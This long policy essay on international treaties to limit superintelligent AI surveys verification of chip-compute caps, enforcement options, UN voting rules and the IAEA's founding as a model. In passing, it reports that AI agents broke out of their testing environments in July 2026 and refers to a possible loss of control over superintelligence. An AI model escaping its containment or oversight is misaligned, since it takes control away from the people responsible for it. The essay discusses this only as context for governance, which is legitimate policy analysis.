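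The Chernobyl disaster is good evidence for this. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. States agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on notification, and because the convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect.

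However, the notification convention only obliged states to tell each other about accidents. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants did not enter into force until 1996. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. They left the hardest part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from them, for a later annex.

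AI governance had a small test of this kind after OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026. Within about two months, governments had responded with a Security Council meeting, a US–China incident channel and the Finnish and Norwegian call. They had no treaty text ready, so they could do little more than make statements and set up talks. If a convention on reporting AI incidents had already been drafted, some governments might have signed it that September.

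A larger crisis might not help in the same way. The United States and China could disagree about its cause, or each could decide that it needed more powerful AI to protect itself. If the crisis were the loss of control over an ASI, there might be no chance to negotiate afterwards. Prepared texts are therefore more useful for responding to accidents and misuse than as the main plan for preventing ASI.

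Draft rules take few resources to produce, though, and middle powers could write them without anyone's permission. A coalition could draft a full protocol with limits on training, apply the easier parts among its own members, and have the rest ready if Washington and Beijing changed their minds. This work would be useful even if the superpowers-first route was the one that succeeded.

### When the first step becomes the last

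Weak agreements sometimes stay weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and they still had none in 2025. A government under pressure over AI could similarly cite its signature on the Paris Call as proof that it had acted.

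The history of air pollution is more encouraging. The 1979 convention asked its members only to limit pollution "as far as possible", but it gave them shared measurements of how sulphur drifted across borders, and they later added several protocols with binding cuts. West Germany resisted cuts until the early 1980s, when its scientists found widespread damage to German forests. Because monitoring and regular meetings were already in place, other governments could quickly make use of West Germany's change of position.

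Whether a weak first agreement does harm depends a lot on what it contains. An early AI agreement would be more likely to grow stronger if it included a date for negotiating the first protocol, common measurements that members had to publish, and a procedure for tightening limits by vote. The Paris Call provides for some common measurement but doesn't set a date for negotiating a protocol or include a procedure for tightening limits. Guterres's deadline and the G20 leaders' summit both fall in November 2027. If they produce only another declaration, governments that want binding limits will have a strong case for opening negotiations among themselves.

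## Checking and enforcing the rules without the Security Council

A coalition that set binding limits would have to detect violations and stop them. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue for any agreement restricting ASI is whether anyone could verify compliance and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Only members of the coalition would have agreed to the limits or to inspections.

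### When the suspect is a member

Suppose a member declares 10,000 H100 chips, but sales records show that companies in that country bought 12,000. The MIRI draft contains the most detailed procedure for handling such a discrepancy, and a coalition without the superpowers could copy most of it.

Under the draft, each member gives the technical body a register of its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days. The member must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Inspectors can compare the register with the records of chipmakers and distributors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work well for new chips, because few factories make them. Older chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million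 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Inspectors can check where some chips are remotely by timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, but it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. If the 2,000 missing chips were still in boxes, inspectors would have to search for them in person.

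*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors, who would already be visiting the declared data centres, check their design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants. But visits can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

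If the missing chips were not found, another member could complain. The suspect would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. Two thousand H100s need about six days to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations, so a prohibited run could finish just as the inspectors arrived. A member with strong evidence could request an inspection immediately.

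The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for approving challenge inspections. The MIRI draft requires consensus, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory request.

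Once inspectors found the chips, the coalition could suspend the offender's voting rights. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did this to Syria in April 2021, after investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The attacks had taken place three and four years earlier, and losing its voting rights did the Syrian government very little harm.

An AI coalition could withhold more valuable benefits, such as new chips, repairs and access to shared computing centres. It could also require chips with built-in locks that stop them from working unless several members regularly renew the chips' licences. Scher and colleagues mention this as an option for dealing with states that leave the agreement. Letting a licence lapse would not require a vote on sanctions, but the locks would have to resist tampering by a government, and developing secure ones could take two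 to five years.

If these penalties failed, the members could impose collective sanctions, as in the middle-power agreement. The offender might then withdraw. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that had already hidden 2,000 chips would probably not hand over the rest, so members would do better to cut off supplies at the first serious violation than to rely on this clause.

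### When the suspect never joined

Members could look for a non-member's large data centres from outside the country. The table combines the cluster sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten studied with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly each cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations.

| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Visible from space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | About 3 hours | Yes, and hard to conceal |
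| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A little over a day | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Unreliable, because its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 117 days | No, it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can observe a state without its permission. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A cluster small enough to escape detection by satellite could exceed the MIRI cap in less than two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state that tried could perhaps hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

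Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and electricity records usually require the cooperation of its utilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a state may also be able to generate its own power covertly, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts and some naval reactors produce power on that scale.

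Members that make chips or chipmaking equipment would also have sales records. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could detect and deter ASI projects in countries outside it. American companies design most of the chips and run the largest clouds, so a coalition without the United States could detect much less. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

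Data centres in the United States and China would be easier to find than to monitor. The largest American sites are publicly known, and intelligence agencies probably know of most of the large Chinese ones. Without consent, outsiders cannot see whether the chips in a building are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers, and they cannot count the operations in a training run. They would also have trouble spotting a better training method that made a small cluster dangerous.

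Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. The MIRI draft would offer them and their families asylum and cancel confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking. A coalition could offer asylum to employees of American and Chinese laboratories, but their governments could still prosecute them if they stayed at home.

Middle powers would have to build some of this capacity themselves, because a coalition investigating American data centres could not depend on American satellites. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying.

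### Asking the Security Council

The founders of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies expected the Security Council to deal with the worst offenders. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report violations of inspection agreements to the Council and the General Assembly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must do the same in especially grave cases.

Only the Council can bind every state to sanctions or authorise force beyond self-defence. Duties under the UN Charter also override other treaties (Article 103), so a state could not cite a trade agreement to justify continuing to sell chips to the offender. But neither referral clause obliges the Council to act, and its record is poor.

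| Case before the Council | Response |
|---|---|
| North Korea refused nuclear inspections (1993) | A request to cooperate, but no sanctions |
| North Korea expelled inspectors (referred in 2003) | No resolution until it tested missiles and a nuclear bomb in 2006, then sanctions |
| Iran hid nuclear work (referred in 2006) | Sanctions within eleven months, and tighter ones by 2010 |
| Syria built an undeclared reactor (referred in 2011) | No resolution |
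| Syria used chemical weapons (sanctions vote in 2017) | Russia and China vetoed sanctions |

The IAEA referred the four nuclear cases, while the 2017 vote followed an investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons agency. Only on Iran did the Council impose sanctions within a year. It later tightened sanctions on North Korea several times, unanimously, up to 2017, but by then North Korea had tested six nuclear bombs. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. Eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, then set up their own monitoring team.

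Negotiators found a way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could veto the return of the sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI coalition could adopt a similar rule, under which penalties would take effect unless a large majority voted against them.

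A referral clause would still be worth including in an AI treaty. If a small state without a powerful ally became a refuge for dangerous AI projects, all five veto-holders might agree to sanctions. But the clause would not help against the United States or China, because either could veto sanctions against itself.

### Sanctions and countermeasures

States can impose sanctions together without the Council, and these can hurt more than the Council's own. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States tightened its banking sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, which helped to bring about the 2015 deal. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 204 uses of sanctions and judged about a third at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy, and lower for more ambitious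 aims, which would include getting a superpower to give up ASI.

The main weakness of sanctions without the Council's approval is that other countries can keep trading with the target, as China and India did with Russia after 2022. Many governments also dislike such sanctions. Since 1996, the General Assembly has regularly passed a resolution criticising "unilateral coercive measures" (Gaston, Hinkhouse and Nickel, 2025, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 79th Session*). A coalition that needed large developing countries to reach its population threshold would have to take this opposition seriously.

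Members could go further against a member that breaks the agreement by using countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a trade treaty, but a state may take them in response to another state's violation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to get the offender to comply, not to punish it, and cannot involve force.

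Normally only an injured state can take countermeasures, but the Commission treats some violations as injuring every party to a treaty, and gives disarmament as an example. A member's secret ASI project would probably qualify, because it would endanger the members that had kept their promises. But a non-member that trained a large model would not have broken any promise, so the coalition would struggle to justify suspending its existing treaties with that state.

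### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly can take up a case when a veto blocks the Security Council. Uniting for Peace, a procedure the Assembly created in 1950, lets it meet in emergency session within 24 hours. The procedure has become more relevant as vetoes have increased. United Nations University's *The World Needs an Assembly, Not a Board, of Peace* counts five vetoes in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024, compared with an average of three or four a year during the Cold War.

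The Assembly has sometimes achieved a lot this way. When Britain and France vetoed action over their invasion of Egypt in 1956, the Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. It can also recommend sanctions. In 1951 it called for an embargo on arms and oil to China over the Korean War, and in 2024 it recommended sanctions on Israel.

But governments are free to ignore these recommendations. Gaston (2026) explains in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* that Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly no additional powers, and that coercive measures must still go back to the Council. In March 2022, 141 states demanded in an emergency session that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting.

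In an AI case, the Assembly could recommend a chip embargo, publish evidence or create an investigating body, but investigators would need the host state's consent to enter. The Assembly would also be slow. Gaston and colleagues found that in 33 of 45 crises it waited until the Council had acted or failed to act. It has recently responded to vetoes in less than a month, according to United Nations University, but that is long enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100s to pass the MIRI cap twice. A two-thirds Assembly vote would be more useful for persuading reluctant governments to join sanctions than for stopping a training run.

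### Can AI research count as an armed attack?

The middle-power agreement's self-defence clause goes further than any of these measures, because it treats extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The MIRI draft contains a similar clause, which MIRI describes as allowing narrow, targeted operations if other methods fail. A state carrying out such an attack would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

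Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself just before an attack. The usual test comes from a letter that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in 1841, after British forces had destroyed the steamer Caroline in American waters. Webster said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

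Training an AI model is very far from being an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. It also found that international law does not limit a state's weapons unless that state has accepted the limit. If building a weapon is not an attack, building a computer program that might escape its makers' control can hardly be one, especially since the company may not intend to harm anybody.

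The agreement's supporters could reply that waiting makes no sense if nobody could defend themselves once ASI existed. Some lawyers interpret imminence more broadly, asking whether a state is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack. But the coalition would still have to show that an attack was coming and that this was the last chance to stop it. Scher and colleagues themselves say nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities.

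Past strikes on nuclear sites are the closest precedents, and they mostly count against the clause. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. When Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, concluded that the strikes were almost certainly illegal because Iran was not about to attack. The United States joined the strikes nine days later. Neither country suffered any legal penalty, so powerful states can evidently get away with such attacks. But a treaty among middle powers could not make it lawful to attack a state that never joined, because members can give up only their own right to complain.

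The bigger problem is that a middle-power coalition's likely targets would be the United States and China, whereas under the MIRI draft those two would normally act together against a weaker state. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Among the coalition's likely members, only France and the United Kingdom do, and neither would want to risk nuclear war over a data centre.

Even a successful strike might gain little time. American officials' estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years. An AI company could keep copies of its model elsewhere and move the work to other chips. Cyber sabotage would carry less risk of war, but the leading AI states have some of the best cyber defences.

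In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines a prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or even military strikes to stop rivals from building ASI. If this prediction is right, Washington and Beijing might deter each other without any treaty. A middle-power clause would add little, and it would give either country an argument for attacking the other. It would also put off governments that would otherwise accept inspections and export controls. The coalition would probably be better off without the clause.

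### Which treaties achieve their aims

Statistical research suggests that enforcement matters. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make these less successful treaties more effective.

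This finding is important for an AI agreement, but it does not prove that adding penalties would make one work, because governments may accept strong enforcement only when they already intend to comply. Studies of an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments show how much this can matter. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had accepted the rule were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, accounted for differences between states that had and had not accepted the rule, and found a much smaller effect.

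Security treaties can still make a difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for the same problem and found that states ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA's inspections probably contributed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

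This evidence is mainly about states that joined. It gives a coalition good reason to agree on inspections and penalties for its members at the start, when each still wants the others to accept the same rules. It is much weaker evidence that penalties would stop the United States or China from building ASI outside the agreement.

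## Seats, votes and legitimacy

Members that settle inspections and penalties before an agreement starts also have to settle who decides whether a member has cheated and whether a limit should change. The United States and China are unlikely to join a body that can regularly outvote them on a technology they consider vital, but other states are unlikely to respect a body in which their own votes make no difference.

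### One proposal under different rules

Imagine an AI agreement with 60 members, including both AI superpowers. One of them proposes lowering the cap on training from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. The figures below are invented, but they roughly match how people and computing power are spread around the world.

| Members | Number | Vote | Share of members' population | Share of members' AI computing power |
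|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | Against | 5% | 60% |
| China | 1 | Against | 22% | 15% |
| Rich middle powers | 18 | For | 13% | 20% |
| Most developing countries | 30 | For | 45% | 4% |
| Other developing countries | 10 | Against | 15% | 1% |

The supporters are 48 of the 60 members. They have 58% of the population but only 24% of the computing power, so the result depends on the voting rule.

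| Rule | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, with a two-thirds majority | 80% of members | Passes |
| Votes in proportion to computing power, with a simple majority | 24% of votes | Fails |
| A board of 15 with reserved seats for both superpowers but no veto | 11 of 15, if the other seats divide as the membership does | Passes |
| 55% of members, with 65% of the population | 80% and 58% | Fails |
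| Two-thirds of members, with a majority of the six leading AI states | 80%, and four of six | Passes |
| Two-thirds of members, with a majority of the two leading AI states | 80%, and neither of the two | Fails |
| Consensus | 80% of members | Fails |

The General Assembly gives each state one vote. This treats states equally but not people, since two-thirds of the UN's members, with less than a tenth of the world's population, could in theory outvote the rest. Neither superpower would accept a binding cap on those terms.

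Weighted votes can give one state too much power. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. If an AI body weighted votes by computing power, the United States could also pass decisions without any other state's support.

A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. The European Union uses the rule in the fourth row for many of its laws. In the example, China's support would raise the population share from 58% to 80%, and the proposal would pass. China would therefore have much more influence than the United States.

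The Montreal Protocol has used two kinds of double majority. At first, tightening a limit required a two-thirds majority of parties that together accounted for at least half of all parties' consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries, which protected each group from the other without giving any single state a veto. A similar rule for AI could require a separate majority of leading states, but its effect would depend on how many states counted as leading. In a group of six, the other four could outvote the two superpowers. If the superpowers were the only members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

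A superpower may find membership worthwhile even without a veto. Suppose membership brings the United States 10 units of benefit a year, and losing a vote on the cap would do it 80 units of harm. It gains from joining if its chance of losing such a vote is below one in eight each year. A voting rule that makes defeat rare could therefore be enough, though a government that thought ASI would decide its future would put the harm far above 80.

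Members could also use different rules for different decisions. A simple majority of a board could order inspections, while a change to the cap would need a double majority. In 1956 the founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached a similar compromise.

### How the IAEA began

After the Baruch Plan failed, the next attempt at an international nuclear body started smaller. President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and American officials gave the Soviet ambassador an outline the following March. The Soviet Union wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons first. On 1 May 1954, according to Fischer's history of the agency, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation.

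To go ahead without the Soviet Union, the United States had to change the plan. Eisenhower had wanted the agency to be a bank where the nuclear powers would deposit uranium and plutonium to shrink their stockpiles. American deposits had little point without Soviet ones, so by November the United States was suggesting a clearing house that would only arrange supplies.

In early 1955 the United States, Britain and France began drafting a statute in Washington with five uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Portugal and South Africa. They planned to set up the agency first and invite other states afterwards. That July, fourteen months after the American ultimatum, the Soviet Union agreed to take part. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the group, and the twelve states finished a new draft in eight weeks in early 1956.

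Eighty-two states then met at UN headquarters in New York to settle the text. Because this was a conference of states rather than a UN meeting, the Security Council had no say in it. Any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which favoured the twelve drafters. Even so, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, found in *Atoms for Peace* that about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. The conference adopted the statute unanimously in October 1956.

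The statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. If each of those five had independently been 80% likely to ratify, the chance of getting at least three would have been 94%, against 33% for all five. The rule kept the agency from starting without serious nuclear powers but gave none of them a veto. The statute took effect in July 1957, with 26 ratifications.

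India devised the formula for dividing the seats on the agency's Board of Governors. The five states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" would have seats as long as they stayed ahead. So would the most advanced state in each region that had none of those five. A few seats would alternate among smaller suppliers, and the full membership would elect ten more governors, for a total of 23. The formula named no countries, and as the Board grew to 35, the group of most advanced states grew from five to ten and came to include China. The Security Council, by contrast, still has the permanent members the Charter named in 1945.

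### What the compromise bought and cost

The founders gave most of the power to the Board, because a few states would supply nearly all the nuclear material. Other states objected from the beginning. Bechhoefer and Stein quote Burma's delegate, who regretted in 1954 that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organise the agency. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, gained powers as more states joined the talks. An amendment from Indonesia and Pakistan, passed by 76 votes to none, let it discuss anything within the statute and make recommendations to members.

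The Soviet Union accepted a Board on which it could be outvoted. In return, the statute required the agency to refer questions of international security to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This avoided the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko by letting a majority of the Board judge whether a state had cheated while keeping the strongest punishments subject to the veto.

The Board used this power against Syria in June 2011, when it voted 17 to 6 to report an undeclared reactor to the Council, with Russia and China voting against. The Council did nothing. A board that gives powerful states reserved seats but no veto can issue an official finding that one of them dislikes, and anyone who wants to impose sanctions can use that finding as evidence.

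Broad agreement on the International Atomic Energy Agency also meant that members had few duties. They had to pay their share of the budget, but they had to accept inspections only if they received the agency's help. India, with some Soviet support, opposed stricter safeguards and got inspectors' rights limited to what was relevant to each project. The planned bank of nuclear material was never created, partly because many members of the US Congress preferred to supply other countries directly. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that by 1957 none of them looked likely to happen soon.

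Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed a clause allowing the agency to inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought this naive, since no sensible government would ask. After 1970, the clause became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency already had the staff and authority for a much stricter system before governments were ready for one.

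The seats also caused problems. South Africa held the African seat under apartheid until 1977, because the formula assigned seats by level of technology, regardless of how a government treated its people. The government in Beijing had no place in the agency until 1971, when the Board recognised it as China's representative. It did not decide to join until 1983.

The IAEA is a good model for a body with room for the great powers, but a weaker one for a coalition that begins without either superpower. The United States led the founding group and controlled much of what other states wanted, and it promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 at the end of the New York conference. The Soviet Union also had reason to fear being left outside while its rival won friends by supplying reactors. Middle powers have little comparable to offer on AI, and because both superpowers would be outside their coalition,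 neither would have the Soviet Union's reason to fear exclusion. The closer parallel today is a body that one superpower founds and leaves open to the other.

An AI coalition could still copy the seats and the ratification rule. It could reserve board seats for the five states most advanced in AI and leave them empty until those states joined. The United States and China would then know exactly what they would get by joining, but neither could delay the start.

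### Large majorities without the leading developer

The General Assembly has already shown that it can outvote a superpower on AI. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote, and eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states backed it. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but that consensus did not last.

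| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
| Members of the scientific panel, full Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against |
| AI governance and development, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Against |

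Only Paraguay sided with the United States in the vote on the panel. The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (The Pioneer, *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*).

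That majority got the panel's supporters what they wanted, because the panel needed scientists, a budget and a mandate, and the Assembly could provide all three. The panel even has two American members, who serve in a personal capacity. An AI safety body could probably do a lot of its early work this way, including publishing research, setting common definitions and collecting incident reports from states willing to send them.

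The votes on military AI had less effect. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the 2025 text could lead to centralised global control of a critical technology, though it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The total in favour still rose by one vote, so the total alone does not show that the United States, the world's leading AI developer, had changed sides.

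The text on nuclear weapons called for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with four of the five veto-holders (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian research institute, suggests that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. It also notes that the United States, Britain and France support human control in principle. They seem to have objected mainly to letting the Assembly set the terms. If so, the states whose conduct a majority wants to change may reject its text even when they agree with the substance.

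Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons show the difference a voting rule makes. In the same session, the Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call for work towards completing the elements of an agreement on them. But the Geneva talks doing this work require consensus, and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was holding them up. The majority could adopt a treaty elsewhere, as the states that banned landmines did, but that treaty would not bind Russia.

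The UN committee vote of November 2026 should worry anyone planning a coalition of middle powers. Russia had proposed a text supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which nearly every state had accepted a year earlier. The text stressed technology transfer and "digital sovereignty". EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and the United States all opposed it. Cuba defended it, arguing that developing countries needed a meaningful part in making the rules. Canada said that its objections, and those of Australia and New Zealand, were mostly about procedure. The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December.

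Only 79 of the 193 UN members voted for the Russian text, so its sponsors have a weak claim to represent the world. But most of the rich states likely to found a coalition opposed it, and many of its supporters were developing countries that the coalition would need. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. A coalition could meet that objection cheaply by paying for those countries' delegates.

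### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization gives China its own international body with broad membership. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. Any state may join. A Council of members will take decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members by November and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

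The organisation is broad in numbers. The 37 states on SESEC's list have about 40% of the world's population, twice the share needed to bring the middle-power ASI agreement into force. China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people, but the other 36 states still have about 23% of the world's population. Members such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are too large and independent to be Chinese clients.

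A broad membership does not settle who controls the rules, however. SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own and could end up adopting Chinese standards in practice. Two fair tests would be whether the Council can decide something that China opposes and whether any of its rules restrain Chinese developers. The organisation has not yet had an opportunity to pass either. The IAEA passed a version of the first, since the United States and the Soviet Union could each be outvoted on its Board.

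The organisation's priorities are training people, access to AI and industrial cooperation, and it sets no limit on training runs. Caixin Global reports that China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and regional centres for AI applications. That is a fairly small offer for more than 100 countries, but it is available now. A coalition that wants developing countries to accept inspections will have to compete with an organisation that asks much less of them.

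A middle-power coalition could compete directly with China's organisation for members. Without India, the coalition might need Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil to reach its population threshold, and all three have joined China's organisation. Nothing in that organisation's stated aims would stop them from joining both. Kenya and South Africa are also members of China's organisation, and they signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI in September.

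An American-led body would have to meet the same test. A body led by one superpower can count as broad if the other members can outvote the leader and the rules apply to the leader too. Pax Silica has rich members on several continents, but the United States is not going to let it slow down American companies. So far neither superpower has accepted these conditions in any body that deals with AI.

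### Fair procedures and good results

Governments usually defend an agreement by pointing either to how its members make decisions or to what it achieves. Political scientists have used survey experiments to test which argument persuades ordinary people.

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They randomly varied what people read about the procedures and results of international organisations, then asked how much confidence people had in those organisations. Both procedures and results affected the answers. More of the tested qualities affected confidence in economic organisations than in security organisations, and the fewest affected confidence in climate organisations. An AI agreement would combine economics with security, so it is hard to say which pattern it would follow.

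People's opinions of an international organisation also depend on who is praising or criticising it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) tested messages about five international organisations on almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and governments and civil society groups had more influence than the organisations themselves. If an American president called an AI coalition an attack on American jobs, the secretariat would have trouble repairing the damage by explaining the coalition's voting rules. American scientists and campaigners might do better.

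An agreement can win more public support when more countries join it. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was higher when more countries took part, when costs were lower, when countries shared those costs in a way that people thought fair, and when there was a small penalty for missing a target. This mildly favours the coalition-first route, but a small founding group would begin with the least popular version of its agreement, because few countries would have joined.

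Fair procedures have limits, though. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran a large number of experiments on decisions by democratic governments and found that whether people liked the outcome mattered far more than how the government had reached it. A worker who lost a job because of a cap on AI training would probably not feel much better to learn that a double majority had approved the cap.

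None of these experiments dealt with an agreement to limit AI, and they measured quick reactions to short descriptions, while a real agreement would face years of argument. They are mainly useful to drafters as a warning against relying on either procedure or results alone. A coalition that has not yet prevented anything can point only to its procedures, so its early choice of members and voting rules matters more.

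### Who is left out

Developing countries have good reason to distrust coalitions of rich states. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI initiatives. Most of the 118 were developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A coalition that began with the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea and sent everyone else a finished text would repeat this pattern.

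Supporters of small groups can reply that somebody has to write the first draft. The eight states that drafted the IAEA's statute were mostly rich, and several of them, including Britain and France, still ruled African colonies. Brazil and India joined the drafters before the text was final, and the other states then changed parts of it by vote. This added about a year and a half to the process. A middle-power coalition could save most of that time by including a few large developing countries from the start.

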